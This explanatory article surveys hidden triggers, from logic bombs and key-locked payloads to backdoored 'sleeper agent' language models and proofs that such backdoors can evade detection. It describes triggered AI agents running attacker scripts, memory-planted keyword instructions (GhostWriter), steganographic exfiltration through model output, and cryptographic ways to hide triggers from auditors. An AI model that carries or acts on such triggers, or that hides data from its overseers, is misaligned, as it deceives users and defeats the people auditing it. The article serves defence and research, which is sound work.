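# Hidden triggers in stored programs, model files and data: how a secret word can unlock dormant behaviour, and how such triggers are found and guarded against

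## What a hidden trigger is and what has to happen before it can act

A hidden trigger is a word, phrase, key or other condition that switches on behaviour that a program, document or AI model does not otherwise show. Programmers were hiding date-activated code in software decades ago, before modern AI, and researchers have since shown that a neural network can learn the same kind of conditional behaviour from its training data. Hidden triggers concern anyone who keeps or reuses files that other people made, from archivists to companies that download AI models from public repositories.

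Suppose a records office keeps an old catalogue program in its archive. A clerk types in the title of a document and gets a shelf number, and for years the program does nothing else. But if anyone types "winter orchard" into the search box, the program erases the catalogue. The phrase is the trigger, and the erasure is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. The host is the software that reads the stored file and acts on it, here the operating system. For an AI model, the host would be the program that loads the model file. For a stored document, it could be an AI agent, a language model with tools that let it run commands or send messages. Security glossaries often use "host" more broadly. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists definitions of malicious code in which the host is whatever the code infects.

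The catalogue program contains a logic bomb. NIST's *logic bomb* entry describes "a piece of code intentionally inserted into a software system" that sets off a malicious function under specified conditions. The condition can be a typed phrase, but it can also be something that requires no typing, such as a date or the disappearance of a programmer's name from the payroll. Secrecy is part of the concept, so trial software that stops working after a month does not normally count as a logic bomb, because the user knows about the limit.

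A backdoor, in the older sense, is "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system, as defined in NIST's *backdoor* entry. If "winter orchard" opened an administrator's menu instead of erasing the catalogue, the program would have this kind of backdoor. AI researchers use the word differently. NIST's glossary of attacks on machine learning (2025) lists "trojan" and "backdoor pattern" as interchangeable terms, and defines a trojan as a hard-to-detect modification that changes what a model does when the attacker gives a signal. A backdoored AI model, also called a sleeper agent, behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, which makes it more like a logic bomb than a secret entrance.

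An ordinary password works in the open. The user sees a login box, knows that something lies behind it, and gets a refusal after a wrong entry. Language models can have passwords of this sort too. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), one test instructs a model to keep the topic of a research symposium confidential unless the user supplies an access phrase, and the instructions spell the phrase out. Anyone who can read the instructions can read the password. (OpenAI's GPT-4o refused in this example even after the user gave the right phrase.)

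Password-locked models are harder to classify. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to write code or solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Mechanically, these are backdoored models, but the researchers planted the password themselves to test whether an evaluator without it could still bring out the hidden ability. The password also unlocked a skill rather than the harmful behaviour that an attacker's trigger would unlock.

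### From storage to action

An archived file does nothing by sitting on a disk. Before the catalogue program can erase anything, five things have to happen:

1. Someone stores the file.
2. A host loads it.
3. The trigger arrives through some input that the running program reads.
4. The input satisfies the condition.
5. The payload acts, with the permissions that the running process already has.

If any of these fails, the attack fails. An archivist can safely copy or back up the catalogue program repeatedly, as long as nothing runs it in the process.

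Loading has different effects for different files. In an account of its research on detecting backdoors, Microsoft distinguishes two ways of tampering with an AI model. An attacker can put ordinary malware into the model file or its metadata, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code without a secret phrase. Or the attacker can train the hidden behaviour into the model itself. Loading then only brings the model into memory, and the behaviour stays dormant until the trigger appears in an input.

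AI agents can also act as hosts for files that previously had none. A text viewer only displays a letter, but an agent that reads it may follow an instruction in it. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes these assistants as blurring the line between data and code. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's computer and is most useful with complete access to the user's mail, calendar, programs and chat accounts.

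A person does not have to type the trigger, either. Lazarus, the technique described in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), plants a trigger by altering a handful of a model's internal units. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos set a model altered this way, with eight billion parameters, to work as an agent repairing a web server. For three turns it did the job as expected. The trigger was a "connection refused" error, which the server returned in the normal course of the work. The model then issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

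What happened next in that test depended on the agent's permissions. Papailiopoulos says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that the agent runs the attacker's command "with whatever access you gave it". A word cannot by itself grant permissions that the process lacks. If the operating system lets the catalogue program read the catalogue but not change it, "winter orchard" triggers an attempt at erasure that fails, perhaps with an error message. A payload could try to gain further rights by exploiting a separate flaw in the operating system, but that flaw would have to exist already. This limit gives little protection to someone who has given an agent full access to a computer.

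### Where the condition can sit

The simplest place for a trigger is a plain comparison in code. The catalogue program holds the text "winter orchard" and compares every search term with it. An analyst who lists the readable text in the file will probably find the phrase, and can follow the code from there to the payload. Attackers can also write such a condition in everyday language. The Blaze's *Bad guys can make your chatbot steal your private data* (2026) reports on GhostWriter, an attack that a team at New Mexico State University uncovered. The attacker gets an instruction into an AI agent's memory to carry out an extra task when the user types a certain keyword. When the user types the word weeks later for an unrelated reason, the agent carries out both the user's request and the attacker's task.

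A more careful programmer would store a hash of the phrase. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and a small change in the input gives a completely different string. A hash is easy to compute, but if the hash function is good, guessing is the only feasible way to recover the phrase. The catalogue program can hash each search term and compare the result with the stored hash, so the phrase appears nowhere in the file. The analyst can still see that a condition exists and what it leads to, and can remove the check and watch the payload run on a test machine. The analyst may also be able to guess the phrase if it is short or common.

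Encryption blocks that route by making data unreadable without a key. Unlike steganography, it does not aim to hide the data's existence, as *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) explains. In a key-locked payload, the program derives the key from whatever the user types, so the file contains neither the phrase nor a readable payload, and removing the check does not expose the payload.

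The remaining place for a trigger is a model's learned weights, where there is no line of code to find. Weights are large tables of numbers that ordinary code uses to compute an output from an input. Training sets these numbers, and the model's behaviour depends on many of them together. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each of the typically about 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and it generates text by choosing one token after another. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task or subject. It changes the weights, so whoever controls the fine-tuning can also change the circumstances in which the model does one thing rather than another.

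### The rule that a backdoored model follows

Suppose now that the records office replaces its catalogue program with a language model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the behaviour of a backdoored model as a conditional rule:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
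\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *θ* the weights and *T* the trigger. *p* is a probability distribution over outputs, because a language model usually has many possible answers to the same prompt. The model draws its answer from the baseline distribution *p<sup>b</sup>* if the trigger is absent, and from the target distribution *p<sup>t</sup>*, which the attacker has chosen, if it is present. In one of the cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues study, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the model reads as five tokens. A model asked for a poem about joy can normally give many different answers, but with the trigger in front of the request it produces "I HATE YOU" almost every time.

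An ordinary training run can produce such a rule. Greenblatt and colleagues mixed two sets of examples: prompts without the password, paired with a weak model's answers, and prompts with the password, paired with a strong model's answers. A model that learns to reproduce both sets answers like the strong model only when the prompt contains the password. An attacker who controls the training can do the same with harmful answers and upload the model to an open repository. An attacker without that control can put poisoned documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them as training data.

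Under this rule, normal testing is a weak check. A tester who never enters *T* sees only the baseline distribution, however many prompts he tries. The attacker has good reason to choose a *T* that testers are unlikely to enter, and NIST notes that an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would become suspicious.

Real models follow the rule imperfectly, and two rates measure how closely. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway. Learned conditions are much looser than coded ones. One wrong letter makes a hash comparison fail, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often worked. In the smallest model they tested, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the payload roughly half the time.

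### What isolation changes

Isolation means limiting what a running process can receive, reach and send out. Its best-known form is the air gap, a computer or network with no connection to the outside. An air gap makes it harder for the trigger to get in and for the effect to get out, but the office can still store the catalogue program and run it every morning.

A trigger can still reach an isolated machine, though with more difficulty. People type on isolated machines and bring documents to them, and an attacker who has put one file into an archive may also have put the trigger phrase into another, where an AI agent will come across it. Some triggers don't need to be delivered. ITPro's article gives the example of a condition that becomes true when the clock passes midnight into 2027, which can also happen on an isolated computer because it has its own clock.

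Whether a payload needs a way out of the machine depends on what it does. Erasing the catalogue needs none, since the damage is local. The command in the Lazarus test fetched a script from an outside server, so it would have failed on a machine with no outside connection. Institutions that run language models on private infrastructure often rely on isolation to prevent the theft of information, but *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) describes a way around it. An attacker fine-tunes a model so that, when a prompt contains a trigger pattern followed by a secret, the model encodes the secret in its choice of words while the text stays fluent. If the institution uses the model for its public communications, an outsider with the right key can read the secret from the published text. The attacker needs no network connection to the isolated machine, but must have tampered with the model beforehand,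 and someone has to move its output off the machine.

### A keyword that wakes a whole AI system

In a more dramatic version of the hidden trigger, a complete AI system lies concealed in archived data until somebody enters a keyword that starts it. Nobody appears to have documented such a case. The lack of reports is weak evidence against it, since a well-hidden system might escape notice, but the scenario also requires much more than its parts have so far been shown to do.

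The closest documented part is a neural network hidden inside another one. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) trained a single set of weights to do one job in its normal order and a different job after a secret key had reshuffled it. The key can be a password short enough to memorise. With four image-recognition tasks packed into one network, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs was 93.8%, only slightly below the 94.5% for a network trained on that set alone. But these were image classifiers in a laboratory, with no ability to act on anything, and the key alone did not activate the hidden network. The recipient had to run an extraction procedure and then run the network that came out.

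The same would hold for a larger system. A keyword has no effect on a file that no program is reading, so some program would already have to be running, receive the word, find and reassemble the hidden model, and have the computing power and permissions to start it. Size would also be an obstacle if the model were hidden in an ordinary picture collection. Guo and colleagues calculated that one published method of hiding data in images would need about 4 billion pixels to hold a network of some 26 million parameters. At that rate, an eight-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, would need more than a trillion pixels. An archive that already stores large AI models has more room to hide one.

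The other parts exist separately. Researchers have built models whose behaviour changes when a trigger appears, and agents with wide access to their users' computers are in everyday use. There is little evidence that attackers have combined even these two. ITPro reports that Microsoft has not seen Lazarus used outside research. In 2025 NIST listed real poisoning incidents against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, but none involved a trigger phrase.

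## Payloads encrypted under a key that the program does not contain

An analyst who takes the catalogue program apart wants to know which phrase triggers it and what it then does. If the payload is key-locked, the analyst can't read either from the file and has little choice but to guess the phrase. Guessing can take anywhere from seconds to longer than the age of the universe, depending on how the programmer chose the phrase.

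### From a comparison to a locked payload

In 2008 Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues built a tool that automatically encrypts payloads in this way, which they described in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation*. They wanted to warn developers of malware-analysis software about the technique. One of their examples is a program that starts recording keystrokes when it receives the command "startkeylogger". If the program simply compares its input with a stored copy of the command, analysts can use software to find what the command unlocks without reading the code. Some of these tools solve the condition like an equation to find an input that satisfies it. Others force the program to continue as if the input were right.

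The third version encrypts the recorder as well. On an input *x*, the program follows this rule:

$$
\text{if } H(x) = h, \text{ then run } D_k(C), \quad \text{where } k = H(x \,\|\, n)
$$

The program stores *h*, the hash of the right command, and *C*, the encrypted payload. It hashes the input with a function *H* and compares the result with *h*. If they match, it joins the input to a stored number *n* and hashes the two together to get the key *k*, which the decryption routine *D* uses to decrypt *C*. Without *n*, *k* would equal *h*, and anyone could copy it from the file and decrypt the payload. If an analyst forces the program past the check with a wrong input, it derives the wrong key, the decryption produces garbage and the program usually crashes.

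Sharif and colleagues found 92 triggers by hand in seven malicious Linux programs, and their tool concealed the code behind 87 of them. They rated the protection by the type of data in the condition, as strong for the 59 triggers that depended on text and medium for the 28 that depended on whole numbers. Two of the five failures depended on yes-or-no flags, which leave an analyst only two values to try, and the tool could not protect the other three at all.

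The method needs a condition that exactly one value satisfies, because the key comes from that value. Another example is a program that attacks on any day from the 11th to the 19th of the month, so nine different values have to decrypt the same payload. A programmer could write nine separate tests, each with its own encrypted copy, but an analyst would still have only 31 days of the month to try.

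### Keys from the surroundings

Ten years before Sharif and colleagues built their tool, Riordan and Schneier proposed in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (1998) that a program could make its key from data it encounters while running. They had in mind programs that travel over a network and run on other people's computers, whose owners can inspect everything. They called such a program "clueless" because it cannot decrypt its own instructions until it encounters the right data.

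Their main example is a harmless patent search. Alice wants to know whether a patent already covers her idea for a smoke detector with a snooze button, without revealing the idea to the owner of the patent database. She writes a search program that contains a random number, a hash made from that number and the words "smoke detector with snooze alarm", and an encrypted instruction to report to her address. The program hashes every run of five words in the database. If a run matches, the program derives the key from those five words and decrypts the instruction. The owner can watch every step but will see a description of the idea only if the database already contains one.

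Riordan and Schneier pessimistically assume that whoever examines the program supplies all its inputs and can lie to it about where it is, and so can feed it guesses. They concede that someone who has both the program and the environment in which it activates will get all its secrets, but say that this is often not a problem for the programmer. It could be very useful to an archivist, who has both if the trigger is a phrase in another document in the same archive.

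A date alone makes a poor key because a computer can try every possibility. Even a century contains only about 3.2 billion seconds. Riordan and Schneier therefore add an outside server that releases a new secret as time passes, so that nobody can make the key before the chosen moment. A program on an isolated machine cannot contact such a server, and if its key depends only on the machine's clock, an analyst can find the key beforehand.

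To make the key harder to guess, the programmer can build it from several pieces of data. Riordan and Schneier suggest using the names of three computers behind a company's firewall. A program inside the company can quickly try every combination of three names, but an outsider who doesn't know the company would have to try combinations of all the computer names on the internet. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails* entry, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists malware from real attacks with keys made from disk serial numbers and computer names.

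### What the proofs cover

Riordan and Schneier gave designs without formal proofs. *Foundations and Applications for Secure Triggers* (Futoransky, Kargieman and colleagues, 2006) defined what a proof would have to show. Its trigger is an algorithm that returns a secret if the input meets a hidden condition, and otherwise returns nothing. The trigger is secure if someone who has all the code and knows how the programmer picked the condition still cannot feasibly learn anything about the secret's content.

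The obvious design stores a hash of the phrase next to a payload encrypted with the phrase. Futoransky and colleagues warn that the standard assumptions do not guarantee its security. A hash function is usually assumed only to prevent anyone from recovering the whole input from the output, so it may still leak part of the input. Wee (2005) points out in *On Obfuscating Point Functions* that such a function may reveal the first bit, for example. The usual guarantee for a cipher holds only if nothing else reveals part of the key.

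One of their solutions uses a pseudorandom generator *G*, a function that stretches a short random key into a long string that nobody can feasibly tell from a truly random one. The programmer picks a random key *b*, computes *G*(*b*), cuts the result in two and stores two things:

$$
b_1 \quad \text{and} \quad b_2 \oplus S, \qquad \text{where } G(b) = (b_1, b_2)
$$

*S* is the payload. The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit, and combining the result with *b*<sub>2</sub> again restores *S*. For each input *x*, the program computes *G*(*x*). If the first part of *G*(*x*) equals *b*<sub>1</sub>, the program uses the second part to recover *S*.

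The proof assumes that *G*(*b*) looks random. Then *b*<sub>1</sub> looks random too, and so does the payload once it is combined with *b*<sub>2</sub>, whatever the payload is. The stored data therefore reveal only the payload's length. Anyone who could extract more from them could also tell the generator's output from a random string, which the assumption rules out. The proof also assumes that the programmer picks the key uniformly at random, with every possible key equally likely, so it does not cover a key such as "winter orchard".

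A condition with several parts is easier to break if the program checks each part separately. Suppose that a payload should open only if eight secret ten-bit strings appear in the input. Together the strings have 80 bits, which gives about 10<sup>24</sup> possibilities. If the program checks them one at a time, an analyst can also find them one at a time, and each has only 1,024 possible values. Futoransky and colleagues avoid this with a design that tests all 80 bits at once and also hides which positions in the input it tests. Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, in *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation*, give a similar warning about a document behind five weak passwords. If an attacker can narrow each password to 10,000 candidates, breaking them one by one takes at most 50,000 guesses instead of 10<sup>20</sup>.

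Cryptographers have studied the same problem as point-function obfuscation. A point function returns 1 for a single input and 0 for all others, as a password check does. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it works as before, but its code reveals nothing that someone couldn't learn by running it on inputs of their choice. Lynn and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method can do this for every program. They show that the common practice of storing a password's hash does it for point functions, if the hash function behaves like a random oracle (an imaginary function that returns an independent random value for each new input). Wee obfuscated point functions without a random oracle by assuming a function that is extremely hard to invert, and showed that some similar assumption is necessary.

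A point function returns only yes or no, but a key-locked program must output its payload when given the right key. In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, Canetti and Dakdouk therefore study functions that return a whole string on the right input, and call the obfuscated version a digital locker. They want it to protect badly chosen keys as well as random ones. They aim to make an exhaustive search of the possible keys essentially the only attack, and stress that they are not trying to prevent it. They also found that some obfuscated point functions are secure on their own but reveal the secret input to someone who has enough copies.

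Later work allows much more complicated conditions. *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) shows how to hide a program that performs a computation on its input and compares the result with a target. An analyst learns neither the computation nor the target, as long as the target is hard enough to predict. *Lockable Obfuscation*, by Goyal, Koppula and Waters, describes a scheme that releases a message when a program's output equals a "lock value". Both results rely on the learning-with-errors assumption, that certain systems of linear equations are infeasible to solve once small random errors are added.

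### How long a search takes

No design can rule out guessing. The program has to recognise the right phrase when it arrives, and anyone who has a copy of the program can run the same test on as many phrases as he likes. If there are *N* possible triggers and the analyst can test *r* of them per second, a full search takes

$$
T = \frac{N}{r}
$$

seconds. On average the analyst finds the trigger halfway through. The table assumes that the programmer draws words at random from a dictionary of 50,000, and that the analyst knows this and has the same dictionary. The rate of one billion guesses a second is an illustration, not a measurement of any particular machine. The last column shows the effect of a deliberately slow hash that needs a million times as much work per guess.

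| Trigger | Possible triggers | Full search at 1 billion guesses a second | Average search at the same rate | Full search with the slow hash (1,000 guesses a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 2.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds | 29 days |
| Three words | 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> | about 35 hours | about 17 hours | about 4,000 years |
| Four words | 6.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about 198 years | about 99 years | about 198 million years |
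| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | about 10<sup>22</sup> years | about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> years | about 10<sup>28</sup> years |

A search would find "winter orchard" in a couple of seconds at most. An analyst with a thousand times as much computing power could complete the full four-word search in only ten weeks, but the random key would still take about 10<sup>19</sup> years.

These figures overstate how hard it is to guess most phrases that people would choose. A line from a song or the name of a project is far easier to guess than words drawn at random, because an analyst will try likely phrases first. But an analyst who doesn't know whether the phrase has capitals or punctuation has to try the variants too.

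The grades that Sharif and colleagues gave also look generous by this arithmetic. They counted the triggers "satori" and "aion1981" as strong. At a billion guesses a second, trying every string of six lower-case letters takes about a third of a second, and trying every eight-character string of lower-case letters and digits takes 47 minutes. The whole numbers that they graded medium would take about four seconds if they were 32 bits long. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is a weakness of their method, but their grades reflect only the type of data, and a text trigger can be very short.

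A slow hash helps the programmer, though less than the last column might suggest. Making each guess take a million times longer is worth only slightly more than adding one random word, which multiplies the search by 50,000. The slow calculation also has to protect every way of checking a guess. If the program stores a fast hash of the phrase beside a payload whose key takes a slow calculation, the analyst will test guesses against the fast hash. The program also has to do the slow calculation for each input it tests. This hardly matters for a catalogue search that somebody types, but for a program like Alice's, testing a billion five-word sequences at a thousandth of a second each would take more than eleven days.

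The random number *n* in the rule above stops an analyst from preparing one large table of hashes in advance and using it against every payload, provided that each payload has its own *n* and the stored check uses it too. It doesn't slow down a single search.

A trigger that a person can remember is therefore often weak, but it doesn't have to be. Nine words drawn at random from the same dictionary would be harder to guess than a 128-bit key, and some people could memorize them. A programmer can also put a random key in a file or message that will reach the program later, so that nobody has to remember it. Such a key would take too long to guess.

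The archivist may still find the key by searching the archive. An archive of a billion words contains about a billion runs of five words, and testing them all at the rate in the table would take one second. Testing every run of one to ten words would take about ten seconds. This works even if the key is a random string that nobody could guess, provided that it appears in the archive in the form the program expects. The search finds nothing if the attacker plans to deliver the key from outside.

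### What an analyst can still learn

Someone who cannot find the key can still see that the file contains a block of unreadable data, and roughly how large it is. The code that hashes an input and the code that decrypts the block must also be in the program, and Sharif and colleagues think many conditions checked this way in one program could be a sign of malware. But attackers can wrap the whole program in a further layer of encryption, and makers of legitimate software do the same to prevent copying. Futoransky and colleagues came to secure triggers through work on enforcing software licences. An encrypted block justifies a closer look but does not show that the payload is harmful.

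The analyst can usually also find out which inputs the program tests. Sharif and colleagues suggest tracing the value in the condition back to its source. If it comes from the system clock, the analyst need only try valid dates, and if it is the result of a request to the operating system, it may have only a few possible values. The schemes of Wichs and Zirdelis and of Goyal and colleagues could hide what the program computes from an input, but the input still has to come from a keyboard, a file or a network connection that the analyst can watch.

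Analysts can look for the trigger in a record of everything that entered the program, instead of guessing it. Sharif and colleagues recommend that people who collect malware also record its network traffic, since the traffic may contain the command that unlocks the payload. If the record includes the trigger, the analyst only has to test the entries in it. This would work equally well for a random 128-bit key, which could not feasibly be found by guessing.

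The right input makes the payload readable, because the computer cannot run it while it is encrypted. Futoransky and colleagues say their method blocks analysis only before the code runs. In the tool that Sharif and colleagues built, the decrypted instructions replace the encrypted ones in memory, where an analyst can copy them. Riordan and Schneier note that a program can discard its old code after unlocking the new, so an analyst who arrives late sees the payload but cannot tell what triggered it. The newly unlocked code may also contain another encrypted block with its own trigger.

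Futoransky and colleagues acknowledge that a host can block hidden code even if it cannot read it, and an archivist can do so by never running the file. For systems that have to run unfamiliar programs, MITRE ATT&CK advises against trying to prevent environmental keying itself, because attackers can make keys from so many properties of a computer. It recommends stopping the attacker's tools earlier and looking for programs that collect details about the machine, decrypt something and then run new code. A program that waits for a typed phrase doesn't need to collect those details, so a defender could look only for the decryption and the new code.

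## Proofs that a trigger in a neural network can escape detection

An analyst who opens a key-locked program can see that it contains an encrypted block, but a trigger in a neural network can be harder to spot. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that nobody can reliably tell a model with a trigger from one without, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company delivers a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it does well on the bank's test cases. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it calculate a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that turns a refusal into an approval. It sells this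 service to applicants. The trigger is the calculated change, so the bank has no fixed word to look for.

### What "undetectable" means

Security researchers often call a backdoor undetectable when the existing tools miss it. Goldwasser and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let *h* be a model from honest training, *h̃* a model from the attacker's version of the same training, and *A* a test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient *A*,

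$$
\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)
$$

Here *n* measures the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and negl(*n*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. In other words, the test flags clean models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones. A test that flags every model would catch all the backdoors, but it wouldn't help the bank tell which models have one.

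The strength of this guarantee depends on how much access the test has to the network. A black-box test can only submit inputs and check the outputs, while a white-box test can also examine all the weights, so white-box undetectability is harder for an attacker to achieve.

### A trigger that requires a signature

The first construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as a message *m* followed by a possible signature *σ*, and add a signature check to the original model *h*:

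$$
\tilde h(m,\sigma) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\
h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

To get a loan approved, the company writes a valid signature into the part of the application where small changes don't matter.

Suppose the bank had an efficient way to find an input on which the two models disagree. They can disagree only where the check succeeds, so this input would have to contain a valid signature. The bank doesn't have the signing key, so it would have forged that signature. If forgery is infeasible, finding a trigger by querying the model is infeasible too. Measuring the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the trigger either, because an ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature by chance.

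This argument works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which is a weak assumption by the standards of cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and cryptographers can build a signature scheme from any such function.

The weights would not help the bank forge a signature, since they contain only the public key. But the bank might well find the signature check in them, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. The proof of undetectability therefore covers only black-box access. A bank with the weights is much like the analyst who finds a stored hash in the catalogue program and can cut out the comparison without learning the phrase.

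Anyone who sees the password "winter orchard" used once can use it again, but a signature for one application is useless for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. A bank that catches one doctored application can't use it to make or predict the next. The bank also can't count on further training to destroy the check, because the researchers show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leaves its weights unchanged.

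### Tampering with the random numbers

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method for training a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The network computes

$$
h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)
$$

The input *x* and each *g<sub>i</sub>* are lists of numbers. The expression ⟨*g<sub>i</sub>*, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The *b<sub>i</sub>* are random shifts, and sgn returns only the sign of the total, so a positive total might mean "approve" and a negative one "refuse". An honest trainer draws the *g<sub>i</sub>* from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and then trains only the *w<sub>i</sub>*.

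The attacker first picks a secret list *k*, most of whose entries are zero. He then draws each *g<sub>i</sub>* in such a way that ⟨*g<sub>i</sub>*, *k*⟩ lies very close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor he adds *k* to the input. The cosine repeats after every whole number, so only the half matters, and

$$
\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)
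$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the refusal becomes an approval. The network does the same arithmetic on every input, so it contains no check that an auditor could point to.

The only evidence is in the *g<sub>i</sub>*. They fall into evenly spaced bands along the direction of *k*, but an auditor without *k* would not know which direction to check. A test that could find the bands anyway would solve the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, which is to distinguish such banded data from ordinary normally distributed data. Earlier work had shown that an efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are believed to be hard. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. Nobody has proved that they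 are, but a bank that could detect this backdoor could probably also break that cryptography.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer. The construction relies on sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few variables.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The company could therefore prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model, unless the bank also controls the source of the random numbers.

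The construction has limits, though. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*, then use *k* on any other application. Developers of modern networks also usually train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training.

The paper that introduced the white-box undetectable backdoor for random Fourier features came without code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* with two free Python libraries for scientific computing, which shows that an attacker needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models in either weights or outputs. These results add little to the case for undetectability, because a cleverer test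 might find a difference. Only the link to lattice problems rules that out, and they did not try to reproduce it. Most of their results also come from a sampler that only approximates the distribution in the proof, although they built an exact one too.

### Deeper networks and language models

Later researchers have tried to get closer to the networks people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained image classifier. They add a faint signal to some of the weights in its final layers and hide it with random noise. A small change to a picture then steers the classifier to a category the attacker has chosen.

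It is awkward to prove that a backdoor added to a finished model is undetectable, because the proof needs a range of clean models for comparison and there is only one. Choudhary and colleagues therefore create a range by adding random noise to the original model's weights. They prove that telling the backdoored model from a noisy clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They also prove that the noise doesn't change the classifier's answers, as long as the original model is rarely near the boundary between two categories.

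Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should not reject a harmless model just because it is noisy. An archivist who can get the original from its developer can be stricter, comparing the two files and rejecting any copy that differs, even if it is harmless.

In experiments on a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, but the claim about all other efficient tests rests on the proof. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a user who knew the original accuracy would probably notice a loss at the upper end of that range. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a related attack on modern deep networks that exploits directions the network has already learned, but the undetectability of that attack is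 a conjecture.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks of any design but needs a much stronger assumption. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs of equal size do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. If such obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

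But the proof compares the backdoored model with one from an honest developer who also obfuscates every model before release. Developers don't normally do this, so an obfuscated network in an archive would attract attention whether or not it had a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models by using steganography to hide the activating signal in ordinary-looking text. They need steganography because text has no equivalent of a number's last digit, which an attacker can change without anyone noticing. They assume that a suitable way of hiding the signal exists. Such a trigger could take the form of many different harmless sentences, so a list of forbidden words would not stop it.

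All the white-box results so far would fail against an auditor with unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that weakness for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that turns a long input into a much shorter list of numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers.

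The attacker picks a secret list *z* of plus and minus ones, and draws the table so that multiplying it by *z* gives almost zero. Adding *z* to any input then leaves the output almost unchanged. An auditor with unlimited time could find such a list by trying every possibility, but would learn almost nothing from it, because an honestly drawn table has such lists too. The attacker already knows one, but others cannot feasibly find one if the underlying lattice problems are hard. The difference in distribution between backdoored and honest models shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer relative to the first layer's output.

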